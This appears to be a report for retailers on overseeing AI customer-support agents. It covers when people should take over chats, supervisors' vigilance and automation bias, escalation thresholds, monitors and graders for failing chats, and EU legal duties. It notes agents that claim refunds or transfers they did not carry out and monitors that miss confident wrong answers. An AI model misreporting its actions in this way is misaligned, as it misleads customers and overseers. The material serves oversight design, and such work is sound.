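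which happens at about 18%. The spillover might grow as the agent frees more time, so 18% is only a rough guide. But the retailer's agent takes every chat first, and only one customer in ten asks for a person. The retailer therefore has few purely human chats in which such a gain could appear.

It also affects how a company should organise its supervisors. A dedicated team could watch more closely and step in sooner, but its members would lose practice at ordinary service and spend their days with customers the agent had annoyed. Tuck School of Business quotes Lu's objection: "who wants that?" The company would also lose the improvement in ineligible chats if that improvement came from having the same workers do both jobs.

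### From Taobao to a missing parcel

The retailer can't simply apply these numbers to its own agent. More than half of the chats that Taobao's agent handled were about payments, compared with about 7% of all chats on the platform. Fewer than 2% of the agent's chats were about shipping or logistics, so very few customers in the experiment had a missing parcel. A worker may find it easier to explain a failed payment than to find a lost parcel.

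The agent also ran on a language model from 2024. Better models should cause fewer technical escalations, the kind people handled well. Chats with frustrated customers might then make up a larger share of those that need human intervention, even if there were fewer of them. The experiment lasted 17 days, which was too short to show whether customers get used to an agent or whether supervisors lose their skills.

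An employee who can only write messages cannot solve some problems. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer-service employees and more than 250,000 conversations. AI suggestions for replies made the employees 22% faster and their messages more empathetic. But the mood of customers who complained again about the same thing, such as recurring delivery problems, barely improved. The retailer's employee will have the same difficulty with the lost parcel unless she can order a replacement.

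### Three kinds of "early"

Bringing people in early can mean telling the customer early that a person is available, having the person take over early, or having the person reply quickly after taking over. The Taobao data concern when the person takes over. Other experiments have looked at the other two, and sooner was not better in all of them.

Huang and Dootson (2022), in *Chatbots and service failure*, studied when a chatbot should tell customers that a person is available. According to QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, customers were more likely to become aggressive if the chatbot told them this only after it had failed. Customers who knew from the start were calmer, and the researchers recommend putting the offer near the beginning of the script. This supports a visible button for reaching a person, whether or not customers use it.

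The effect reversed for customers who felt they were participating a lot in the service, who reacted worse to an early offer. Huang and Dootson suggest that these customers value the relationship and wonder why the company made them start with a machine if it had people available. This explanation is a guess about motives, but it gives companies a reason to test the wording before using the same offer for everyone.

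A fast reply after the takeover can also backfire. Zhang and Narayandas found that when an employee answered very quickly after a chatbot failure, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies helped to restore trust. Here too the evidence is partly observational. The company introduced the AI suggestions at different times for different employees, and the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* found no sign that employees' characteristics influenced the timing. But the company did not randomize chatbot failures, and the appendices' extra check on the staggered introduction left them out because it averaged each employee's conversations over a day. The data are from December 2020 to November 2021, when chatbots were much clumsier.

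An employee who repeats the problem back to the customer, as she should anyway to check the facts, gives better proof that a person has taken over than a delay does. It would be perverse for the retailer to keep customers waiting just to make its staff seem human.

Smaller experiments suggest that it does matter who apologises. In the two experiments of *Who did what and when?*, customers were less satisfied when a chatbot tried to make amends than when an employee did, particularly when the remedy was symbolic (such as an apology) rather than economic (such as money). The chatbot's disadvantage with symbolic remedies was smaller when it acted immediately. In *When customers know it's AI*, participants saw identical replies to complaints about food deliveries, but the emotion in the situation varied, as did whether the reply seemed to come from AI or a person. They thought the AI was competent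 in routine cases but reacted badly to its sympathy in emotional ones, especially once they knew AI had written it.

*Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures* used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person poses as the software. Its human agents softened customers' negative judgements after a failure, while the supposed chatbot made them worse. Together, these experiments give retailers good reason to have a person apologise to an upset customer and to let software handle a small refund. However, the experiments staged their failures, and customers who have actually lost a parcel may react differently.

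### Klarna brings people back

Companies have also returned to human support without running an experiment. Klarna, the buy-now-pay-later company, replaced most of its customer-service representatives with AI in 2024 to cut costs, according to the Tuck School of Business. The AI handled complex problems and delicate conversations poorly, and Klarna later reduced its use of AI and brought people back.

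Klarna's story is often cited as a warning against replacing people, and it fits the Taobao results. But the cause of the change is unclear, because Klarna had no comparable group of customers who kept the old service, and a growing company may need more staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The decision to bring people back is also weak evidence about whether they repaired the conversations they took over. To find out, Klarna would have to compare repeat contact and ratings for similar customers who did and did not reach a person.

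### An experiment on timing

A company could test whether timing matters by randomly assigning when a supervisor takes over a chat. The retailer's software might score each chat for frustration and normally alert a supervisor at 80 out of 100. In the experiment, a random half of the chats that reached 40 would go to a supervisor immediately, and the rest would stay with the AI agent unless they reached 80. The same supervisors would handle both groups, with enough on duty that customers transferred early wouldn't have to wait.

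The retailer must then compare all the chats in one half with all the chats in the other, including those that never reached 80. Comparing early takeovers only with the late ones that happened would repeat the problem in the Taobao comparison, because the late group would include only customers whose mood had got worse.

This makes the experiment larger. Suppose 43% of customers normally write again about the same problem, as on Taobao. An early takeover prevents six percentage points of that among customers who would have reached 80, and half of the chats would have done so. The average difference between the groups is then three points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of significance, the retailer needs

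(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200

chats in each group, or 8,400 in all. If 5,000 chats a month reached a score of 40, the experiment would take less than two months.

The Taobao experiment could not measure what human intervention adds. A third group, in which nobody takes over unless the customer asks, would measure this. The group would need another 4,200 chats, and the retailer should leave out any that involve large sums or a risk of injury.

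The retailer would also learn what early takeover costs. For every 100 chats assigned to early takeover, a supervisor would enter all of them instead of about 50. At six minutes and $2.50 each, the extra 50 takeovers would cost $125. If they prevented three repeat contacts, the retailer would spend about $42 to prevent each one, far more than the $2.50 it would pay for an employee to handle it. On those figures, early takeover would be worthwhile only if it also kept customers who would otherwise have left, so the retailer should record whether customers buy again.

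## Are failing conversations noticed in time?

A supervisor can take over a failing chat only if someone or something has detected the failure. Apart from the customer, this could be a supervisor, the AI agent itself, or a separate program that monitors the retailer's chats.

### Two failures in a thousand chats

At the retailer's failure rate, one in every 500 chats a supervisor sees will contain a serious failure. Even experts are bad at finding things that rare. The closest well-studied comparison is breast-cancer screening, where there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

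*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested clinicians on the same cancers in two settings. In an obvious laboratory test, where half the cases contained cancer, they found cancers that they missed when only 1% of cases did. Low motivation probably doesn't explain the misses, because the clinicians in the 1% setting believed they were reading images of real patients. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms in that setting, though this could be chance. This suggests that people want stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see, which is usually sensible. A supervisor who has just read 400 chats without problems may likewise assume that an odd sentence about returns reflects a rule she has forgotten.

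The retailer's earlier test therefore probably overstated how well its supervisors detect bad conversations. It mixed 50 bad conversations with 950 sound ones, so errors were 25 times as common as in a normal month. The retailer could test supervisors more fairly by planting a few simulated bad chats in ordinary shifts without telling them when. Planting one error in every 50 chats would also give each supervisor about one an hour to find, which might help keep her alert.

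Supervisors may become worse at noticing failing conversations the longer they watch. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* explains that people who monitor displays for rare targets respond more slowly and miss more targets over time. Some researchers think this happens because sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, while others think boredom lets the mind wander. If the resource explanation is right, supervisors need shorter shifts, but if boredom is the cause, more varied work might help as much.

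Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the decline in vigilance, only four of them in real workplaces. One of the four found that radar operators got worse at detecting targets after 30 minutes of searching for submarines, or 45 minutes for aircraft, but it did not report how many operators took part. Another found no decline among 16 operators. The retailer should therefore measure its own supervisors' results hour by hour before it redesigns their shifts.

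### Agreeing with a confident machine

A supervisor can also read a wrong answer and accept it because the agent sounds confident. This is automation bias, and some of the measured effects are very large.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

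*Stuck on Suggestions* found a much smaller figure among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The paper reports automation bias of 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the results for mammograms.

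The strength of automation bias seems to depend on who takes part in the study. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's crowd-work site for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check.

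Retail supervisors know the returns policy, which makes them more like the experts, but their incentives may be closer to those of the crowd workers, especially if each takeover counts against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. Similarly, a supervisor who must open three windows to check a deadline will probably check fewer deadlines.

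People also misjudge how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or contained a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

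In a generic check of a support chat, the supervisor confirms that the agent was polite, answered the question and got a thank-you. A chat in which the agent gives a 14-day limit when the policy limit is 30 days would pass. To catch the error, the supervisor has to compare the number with the policy, but nothing in the chat prompts them to do so.

In interviews before the experiment, one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Another had stopped checking after the AI kept doing good work. A better agent may therefore get less careful supervision, and the failures that remain will be the hardest to see.

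A clearer screen may not help supervisors as much as they think. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. When people were given a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors with large consequences. With a new design that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A retailer that buys a new dashboard should count the errors its supervisors catch, because their opinion of the dashboard could be misleading.

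### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

Doctors who edit AI-drafted messages to patients do much the same job as a support employee who approves an agent's emails. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, studied six radiation oncologists in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios with questions from cancer patients, which an oncologist edited for realism. The six doctors first answered the messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's draft answers until they would be acceptable to send. Each doctor assessed 26 cases, for 156 assessments in total.

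The doctors' own answers averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of every reply into ten categories. In these categories, the edited replies differed clearly from the doctors' own answers but not detectably from the drafts. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own answers, and told the patient to come in less often.

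The doctors also agreed with one another more after seeing the drafts. Cohen's kappa for the content of their replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52. More consistent replies may be good for patients, but Chen and colleagues see the increase as a sign that the doctors had adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the drafts to express their own.

The doctors judged that GPT-4's draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one, mostly because it had misjudged how urgent the case was. In 77% of assessments, they said the draft made them more efficient.

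These figures do not show how often doctors overlook dangerous advice, because the researchers planted no errors and counted only the dangerous drafts that the doctors recognised. The study is better evidence of anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it.

Clinicians at work don't approve every draft they receive either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts 19.4% of the time. At the hospital studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft as a template in 58% of cases. Those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words. They wrote faster but spent longer reading first, so the total time was similar. Across the pilots in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient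 portals*, uptake was low and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. None of these figures shows whether clinicians rejected the bad drafts and kept the good ones.

Anchoring probably carries over to retail. An employee who receives a draft refusing a refund is likely to improve its wording, even though she might have paid the refund if she had written the reply herself. For large claims, the retailer could show her the customer's request and the order first, and the agent's draft only after she has decided. This would take back some of the time the draft was meant to save.

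The rate of dangerous drafts does not apply directly to retail. A retail employee often has an easier task, since she can look up the returns limit, whereas assessing urgency takes clinical judgement. But she has less time per message than a clinician and less reason to worry about a mistake. She can also only check a draft if she sees it before the customer does, and in a live chat the customer may already have acted on the answer.

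### When the agent should ask for help

The AI agent could escalate its own doubtful cases, which would be cheaper than having people watch for them. It can get this wrong by keeping a chat that needs a person (a missed escalation) or by transferring one that it could have handled (a needless one). *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the decision in terms of two costs, a person's labour and a wrong decision. If the person would get the answer right, the agent should escalate when

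chance that the agent is wrong > cost of the person's time ÷ cost of a mistake.

Suppose an escalation takes six minutes of an employee's time, which costs $2.50, and wrongly refusing a return costs $40. The agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong is above 6.25%. If the return is a laptop and wrongly refusing it costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.25%. If a wrong delivery date costs only $1, escalation is never worth the money.

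The rule works only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident agent might estimate a 3% chance of error on the $40 return when the true chance is 10%. It would then keep the chat, at an expected loss of $4, when handing it to a person would have cost $2.50. An underconfident agent that estimates 10% when the true chance is 2% would hand over the chat, spending $2.50 to avoid an expected loss of 80 cents.

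*Act or Escalate?* found that some models were overconfident and others underconfident, and that the same model could be either depending on the subject. A retailer that replaces its model should therefore test its escalation again, even if the new model is more accurate. The paper concludes that robust improvement requires training models to reason explicitly about uncertainty and costs.

Many tests of customer-service agents measure escalation only indirectly. *τ-bench*, for example, grades the final state of the database. When an agent should transfer a customer without changing her order, that state is the same whether the agent transfers her or merely refuses to help.

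*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses an AI judge to classify each conversation as a success, a partial success, a failure, an appropriate transfer, or a request that the agent correctly said it could not resolve. The judge penalises agents for claiming actions they didn't take, such as issuing a refund, but it accepts an announced transfer without further proof unless the agent has a transfer tool. A retailer should be stricter, because a customer who reads "I'm connecting you" and never reaches anyone is worse off than one who knows she has to phone.

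*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) gives the developers' results for a customer triage agent. More than 90% of the agent's handoffs were needed (its precision), and it made more than 90% of the handoffs that were needed (its recall). But precision depends on the share of cases that need a person. If half of the test cases did, and both rates were exactly 90%, the agent would have wrongly handed off 10% of the other cases. At the retailer, where one customer in ten needs a person, the same agent would make as many needless handoffs as necessary ones, so its precision would fall to 50%.

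### Was a transfer needed, and did it happen?

The share of chats an agent transfers can look right even if it transfers the wrong chats. Mazza and Levi address this in SCOPE by checking separately whether a transfer was warranted and whether it took place. Under the policy in their test, a transfer is warranted once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A message doesn't count towards the three if it adds a new question or information that changes the situation.

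One program that their method produced uses a small language model to judge whether a transfer to a human was warranted and whether one happened. The model sees the whole conversation for the first judgment but only the agent's last reply for the second. A live transfer or a support ticket for a human specialist counts as a transfer, but a telephone number for the customer to call does not. If the two judgments don't match, the program counts it as a mistake by the agent.

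Mazza and Levi deliberately made mistakes common in their 286 test conversations:

| | Agent transferred the customer | Agent kept the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer warranted | 74 | 69 missed escalations |
| Transfer not warranted | 70 needless escalations | 73 |

The agent acted correctly in 147 of the 286 cases, so a grader that approved every case would be right 51% of the time. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, graded only 56% of the cases correctly when it received the whole policy at once, but 82% when SCOPE split the policy up. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 69% to 95% with the same change. AFlow, a rival method, did slightly better than SCOPE with GPT-5.4 nano.

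Even an accurate grader gives poor results if the rule it applies is poor. In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a customer asks for a refund because her blender hasn't arrived. She then reports that the tracking page shows someone signed for it, and asks again. After checking with everyone at her address, she asks a third time. The agent tells her to wait three to five business days for a review.

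An early version of the program counted three requests and wrongly reported that the policy required the agent to transfer her. The signature had changed the problem from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery, so her second message didn't count as a repetition. Many customers would still say the agent should have transferred her. The retailer might agree, in which case it should change the policy.

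Counting repeated requests also misses customers who believe the agent's first answer. They never raise the problem again, so the grader marks the agent's decision not to transfer them as correct.

### One right flag in 32

A separate monitor can read every chat while it is still open and never gets bored. Suppose it catches 80% of the retailer's 200 serious failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,800 chats. (The grader of finished transcripts in the earlier example wrongly flagged only 2%, but a live monitor has to decide before it has seen how the chat ends.) It raises

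200 × 0.8 + 99,800 × 0.05 = 160 + 4,990 = 5,150 flags.

Only 160 of the flags, or 3%, mark real failures. False alarms outnumber real failures because sound chats are much more common than failing ones. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds 998 flags a month, while raising the detection rate by one point finds two more failures.

Medical laboratories have the same difficulty when software looks for mislabelled blood samples. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends reporting the share of alerts that are correct, the number of alerts per test, and the time people spend on the alerts.

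The retailer can set a stricter threshold, so that the monitor raises a flag only when the evidence is stronger. The detection rates in this table are invented, but the trade-off is typical:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Sound chats flagged | Flags a month | Flags that are right | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 20,150 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 5,150 | 3% | 40 |
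| Strict | 50% | 0.5% | 599 | 17% | 100 |
| Very strict | 30% | 0.1% | 160 | 38% | 140 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one removes 4,491 false alarms but misses another 60 failures. If a supervisor spends four minutes on each flag at $25 an hour, the retailer saves about $7,600 a month, or $126 for each extra failure it misses. The strict threshold is the better choice if an unnoticed failure costs less than $126, assuming supervisors would have repaired every failure they were shown. If they would have repaired only half, the break-even cost doubles to $252.

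By the same calculation, the loose threshold costs $833 for each additional failure it finds, and the very strict one saves only $18 for each additional failure it misses. If the average failure costs $40, the strict threshold is the best of the four. The retailer could still use the loose threshold for chats about expensive orders.

At the middle threshold, a supervisor reads about 31 false alarms for every real failure, so she may start to dismiss flags too quickly. Failures are still about 16 times as common among flagged chats as among chats picked at random. If she recognises 70% of the flagged failures, she and the monitor together find 112 of the 200.

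A monitor's access to records matters at least as much as its threshold. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up individual lines of a company's accounts while checking AI-written financial briefs for deliberate errors. With no lookups, the reviewer had nothing to compare the briefs with and caught none of the errors. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The middle figures are rough because each level had only 25 defective drafts.

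A monitor that reads only the chat has the same limitation. It can detect frustration, though often too late to rescue the conversation easily, and it can detect when the agent repeats a step, as Xu proposes. It cannot tell that 14 days is the wrong limit, because that requires comparing the agent's statement with the current policy.

### When the customer leaves content

The detectors miss different failures. The table below is a judgement based on the retailer's setup, in which supervisors see the messages but not the order record:

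| Failure | Supervisor | AI agent | Monitor that reads only the chat | Monitor that also checks records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for the same thing three times | Likely to notice | May notice | Likely to notice | Likely to notice |
| The agent gives a 14-day limit and the customer thanks it | Notices only if she reads the message and questions the number | Misses it if it trusts its source | Misses it | Notices if it has the current policy |
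| The agent sends a replacement to the old address | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it | Notices if the customer gave a new address |
| The agent refuses a late return from a customer who was in hospital | Likely to notice if she reads it | May notice | Notices only if the customer protests | Misses it, because the refusal follows the rules |

Adding detectors helps less than their separate catch rates suggest if they all rely on the same signs. In the earlier example, customers recognised 60% of serious failures, so they missed 80 of the 200. If the monitor's 20% miss rate were unrelated to what customers missed, only 16 failures would escape both (200 × 0.4 × 0.2). But a monitor that looks for annoyed customers will tend to miss the failures that customers haven't noticed. In the worst case, all 40 failures it misses are among those 80, so 40 still go undetected.

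Confident wrong answers are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed, because the customer doesn't complain, the agent signals no uncertainty, and the supervisor sees a short, friendly chat. A program that compares every stated price, deadline and promise with the retailer's records would catch many of these errors, and could run before the agent sends the reply. For advice that no record can confirm, the retailer could ask a small random sample of apparently satisfied customers a week later whether it worked.

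## Where low-stakes assistance becomes a consequential decision

The more an agent's confident wrong answers can harm customers, the harder a retailer should look for them. One agent can handle tasks with different levels of risk, such as telling one customer when the shop opens and refusing another a refund.

### Five requests to one agent

Suppose the retailer also lends its customers money. Its agent might then receive these five requests:

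| Request | Harm if the agent gets it wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | A customer at special risk | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | A wasted trip | No, but the harm is small | Someone who can't drive and paid for a taxi | Informs |
| Late parcel | A few days' delay | Usually, with a replacement | Someone waiting for medical supplies | Informs, and may reorder |
| Disputed refund | The price of the goods | Yes, if anyone notices | Someone who needs the money for rent | Pays or refuses |
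| Account closure | Lost store credit, records or access to a service | Sometimes | Someone whose ex-partner asked for the closure | Closes the account |
| Loan application | No credit, or a debt she can't repay | In part, after a delay | Someone already in debt | Explains the form, or assesses her |

The four tests often give conflicting results. A wrongly refused refund is easy to reverse, since the retailer only has to send the money, but a customer who believes the refusal won't challenge it. The retailer should therefore count an error as reversible only if somebody is likely to discover it.

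The distinction between informing and acting is also less useful than it looks. Air Canada's chatbot only gave Jake Moffatt information, but the mistake cost several hundred dollars. An agent that tells a customer she is too late to return her shoes has in effect refused the return, even without changing the retailer's records.

### Why a support bot usually falls outside the high-risk list

For most software, classification as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on whether the provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III, not on the stakes of each case. The list covers eight areas, including employment and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describe it as exhaustive. It does not include tracking parcels, settling refund disputes or answering questions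 about opening hours. Closing an account isn't listed either, unless the system does so by judging the customer's creditworthiness.

The loan application can bring the agent under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's draft limits this to access to essential private services, which include loans, housing, electricity and telecommunications, but not premium credit cards or travel loans. An instalment plan for a laptop probably counts as ordinary credit, but the retailer could argue that one for a holiday does not.

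An agent can discuss credit with customers and still fall outside the list. The draft excludes customer support that explains the terms on an application form, and even support that tells the applicant how particular answers may affect her chance of approval. It also excludes handling complaints after a loan decision, provided that the system doesn't reassess her creditworthiness.

The exclusion for feedback is generous. If the agent tells a customer that people with her income are rarely approved and she closes the window, she goes without a loan but has no refusal to challenge. Lenders could discourage applicants this way to avoid formal refusals, so they should at least record how many people leave after such a message.

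A provider can't avoid the list by splitting the work among components. If one component interviews the customer, another scores her and a third writes the reply, the European Commission would assess them together when their combined output materially influences the decision. It applies the same principle to AI agents that act in linked steps. A component that only files documents can remain exempt if it is separable from the others.

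A human reviewer doesn't change the classification either, because the system's purpose stays the same. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. A system that sorts loan applications by date could qualify, but one that recommends that an employee reject an application could not. A system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their finances or reliability, never qualifies.

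A retailer that adds voice analysis so that upset callers reach a person sooner may also turn a lightly regulated agent into a high-risk system. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, which probably includes a caller's voice. Software that looks for frustration in typed messages doesn't use biometric data, so the retailer could avoid the high-risk classification by working from a transcript of the call.

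Annex III is a poor guide to how much harm a decision can do. The draft treats pricing health insurance as high-risk, but not deciding whether a health-insurance claim is valid. A patient whose insurer wrongly rejects her claim for surgery could lose far more than one who pays slightly too much for her policy. A firm that treats everything outside Annex III as low-stakes would overlook the rejected claim.

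### What the agent must disclose, and from when

Article 50 of the Act still applies to an ordinary support agent. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) includes chatbots for customer support and complaints among its examples. Customers must be told no later than the first interaction.

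The guidelines are not binding, but they recommend more disclosure for agents that take actions. An agent that makes bookings or manages correspondence should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. It should also identify itself again to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it requests authorisation.

A retailer must still disclose that its agent is an AI when employees are available to check the agent's replies. The European Commission exempts AI-written messages only if people have properly reviewed them and sent them as the customer's main contact. The exemption therefore covers an employee who edits a draft email and sends it under her own name, but not one who glances at a queue of outgoing messages. Cursor's AI support agent, "Sam", would need an AI label in Europe today.

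The duty under Article 50 falls on the provider, so a retailer that buys a finished agent relies on the seller to build in the notice. But a company that develops an agent, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. A retailer that commissions an agent and calls it "Mia from the service team" should therefore assume that it is responsible for the notice. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

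The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that it did not postpone the duty on systems that interact directly with people. The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2026: chatbots and agents must disclose that they are AI.
- 2 December 2026: generative systems that were on the market before 2 August must mark their output in a way that machines can detect.
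- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules begin to apply to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices.

A lender that launches its credit agent before 2 December 2027 may not have to comply on that date. Under the amended Act, high-risk systems launched before then come under the rules only once their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Support agents constantly get new instructions, tools and models. Letting the agent approve loans that it previously passed to an employee would presumably count as a significant change, while correcting a sentence in its instructions presumably would not.

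The Omnibus also softened a duty that applies to low-risk agents. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### When a decision has serious effects

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions only if they are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

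The EU's data protection authorities explain in their guidelines on Article 22 that a legal effect changes someone's legal status or rights, including rights under a contract. Cancelling a contract is one of their examples. An effect is similarly significant if it strongly influences a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

An agent that gives opening hours makes no decision about anyone, and one that reports a late parcel usually doesn't either. But if the retailer closes a customer's account because its software flags her for suspected returns abuse, it ends a contract, so Article 22 probably applies. It would not apply in the same way if the customer asked for the closure, since the decision would be hers. The main risk in that case is that the agent closes the account for an impostor.

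Disputed refunds are the hardest of the five to classify. Losing $20 is not serious for most people, but the retailer's refusal concerns a contractual right, and Article 22 sets no minimum amount for "legal effects". In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court applied the article to Ola, a ride-hailing company whose software deducted money from drivers for trips it considered invalid. A retailer could reply that its refusal takes away no right, because the customer can still claim the refund in court. That is true in theory, but few people would go to court for $20. It is safer to treat the refusal of a large refund as covered by Article 22, and to give all customers an easy way to have a refusal reconsidered.

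If the retailer relies on a contract with the customer or her explicit consent to automate such a decision, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Even if an employee makes the final choice, a score can itself be an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was making automated decisions when lenders drew strongly on its scores. By the same reasoning, if the agent labels a refund claim "likely fraud" and employees almost always follow the label, the label may itself be an automated decision.

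A meaningful human review takes a loan decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but the scoring system stays on the AI Act's high-risk list.

### A right to a person in credit assessment

EU consumer credit law covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. Directive (EU) 2023/2225, whose rules member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The right applies even if the assessment is only partly automated, such as when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score.

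The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. She can also express her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her if the decision relied on automated processing and how to contest it.

This right requires more of the employee than a right to reach a person in a support chat. Suppose the software rejects a customer because her income fell last year, and she explains that she was on parental leave and has returned to work. An employee who can only read out the score gives her a limited explanation, but the lender must also be able to review the assessment using what she said.

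The Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 and many "buy now, pay later" plans, but not mortgages. A support agent's offer to spread the cost of a purchase over six months can therefore lead to a consequential decision. The offer is an advertisement until the customer accepts and the software checks whether she can pay. After that, she may have rights that she didn't have when she was asking about delivery.

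### What the AI companies require by contract

Many deployers build their agents on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose usage policies also separate ordinary help from decisions that need a person. The table compares versions from 2024 and 2025. The companies revise these policies, so a deployer has to check the version in its own contract.

| Policy | Uses that need a person | What the person must do | Disclosure to customers |
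|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Consumer-facing advice and decisions in law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing, among others | A qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final or reaches the consumer | Consumer-facing chatbots must disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | High-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, insurance, housing, employment, law and medicine | "Human review" | A ban on deception and impersonation, with no separate notice for chatbots |
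| Google, December 2024 | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in areas such as finance, insurance, housing and employment | "Human supervision" | A ban on deceptively presenting AI content as solely human work |

All three policies would require human involvement in a loan decision, but not in answering a question about opening hours or a late parcel. A $40 refund probably doesn't require it either, although a deployer might wonder whether "finance" includes refunds. Anthropic's description refers to matters such as investment advice, loan approvals and creditworthiness, which suggests that it doesn't.

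How each policy words its oversight requirement matters more than which uses it lists. Anthropic requires a human in the loop in the strict sense, whereas a human on the loop might satisfy Google's "supervision". OpenAI's "review" seems to require someone to look at the decision, but doesn't specify when or how thoroughly.

These policies can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's policy covers insurance claims as well as underwriting, so an insurer would need a professional to review the health-insurance claims that the European Commission leaves off the high-risk list, and this obligation would apply immediately.

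The policies bind the business that accepted the model company's terms, and the company can suspend or end that business's access if it breaches them. Customers are not parties to the contract and generally can't enforce it. A retailer that buys its agent from a support-software firm may not have accepted the model company's terms either, in which case its obligations depend on which of those terms the software firm included in its own contract with the retailer.

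Little is known about how AI companies enforce the review requirements. The cases they publicise mostly concern fraud, hacking and propaganda, and no widely reported case involves a business that lost access because nobody reviewed its loan or insurance decisions. Such a breach would also be hard to detect. The AI company may be able to see the model's recommendation to reject an application, but not whether an employee at the lender then read the file.

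### Refund offers to nearly a million customers

A large experiment has tested an agent in the middle of this range, where decisions involve usually modest sums of money. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang worked with a global e-commerce platform and randomly divided nearly one million customers into two groups. One group followed the usual process, in which customers must return the product to get a full refund. The other received offers from an AI system that examined the evidence and proposed a partial refund without a return.

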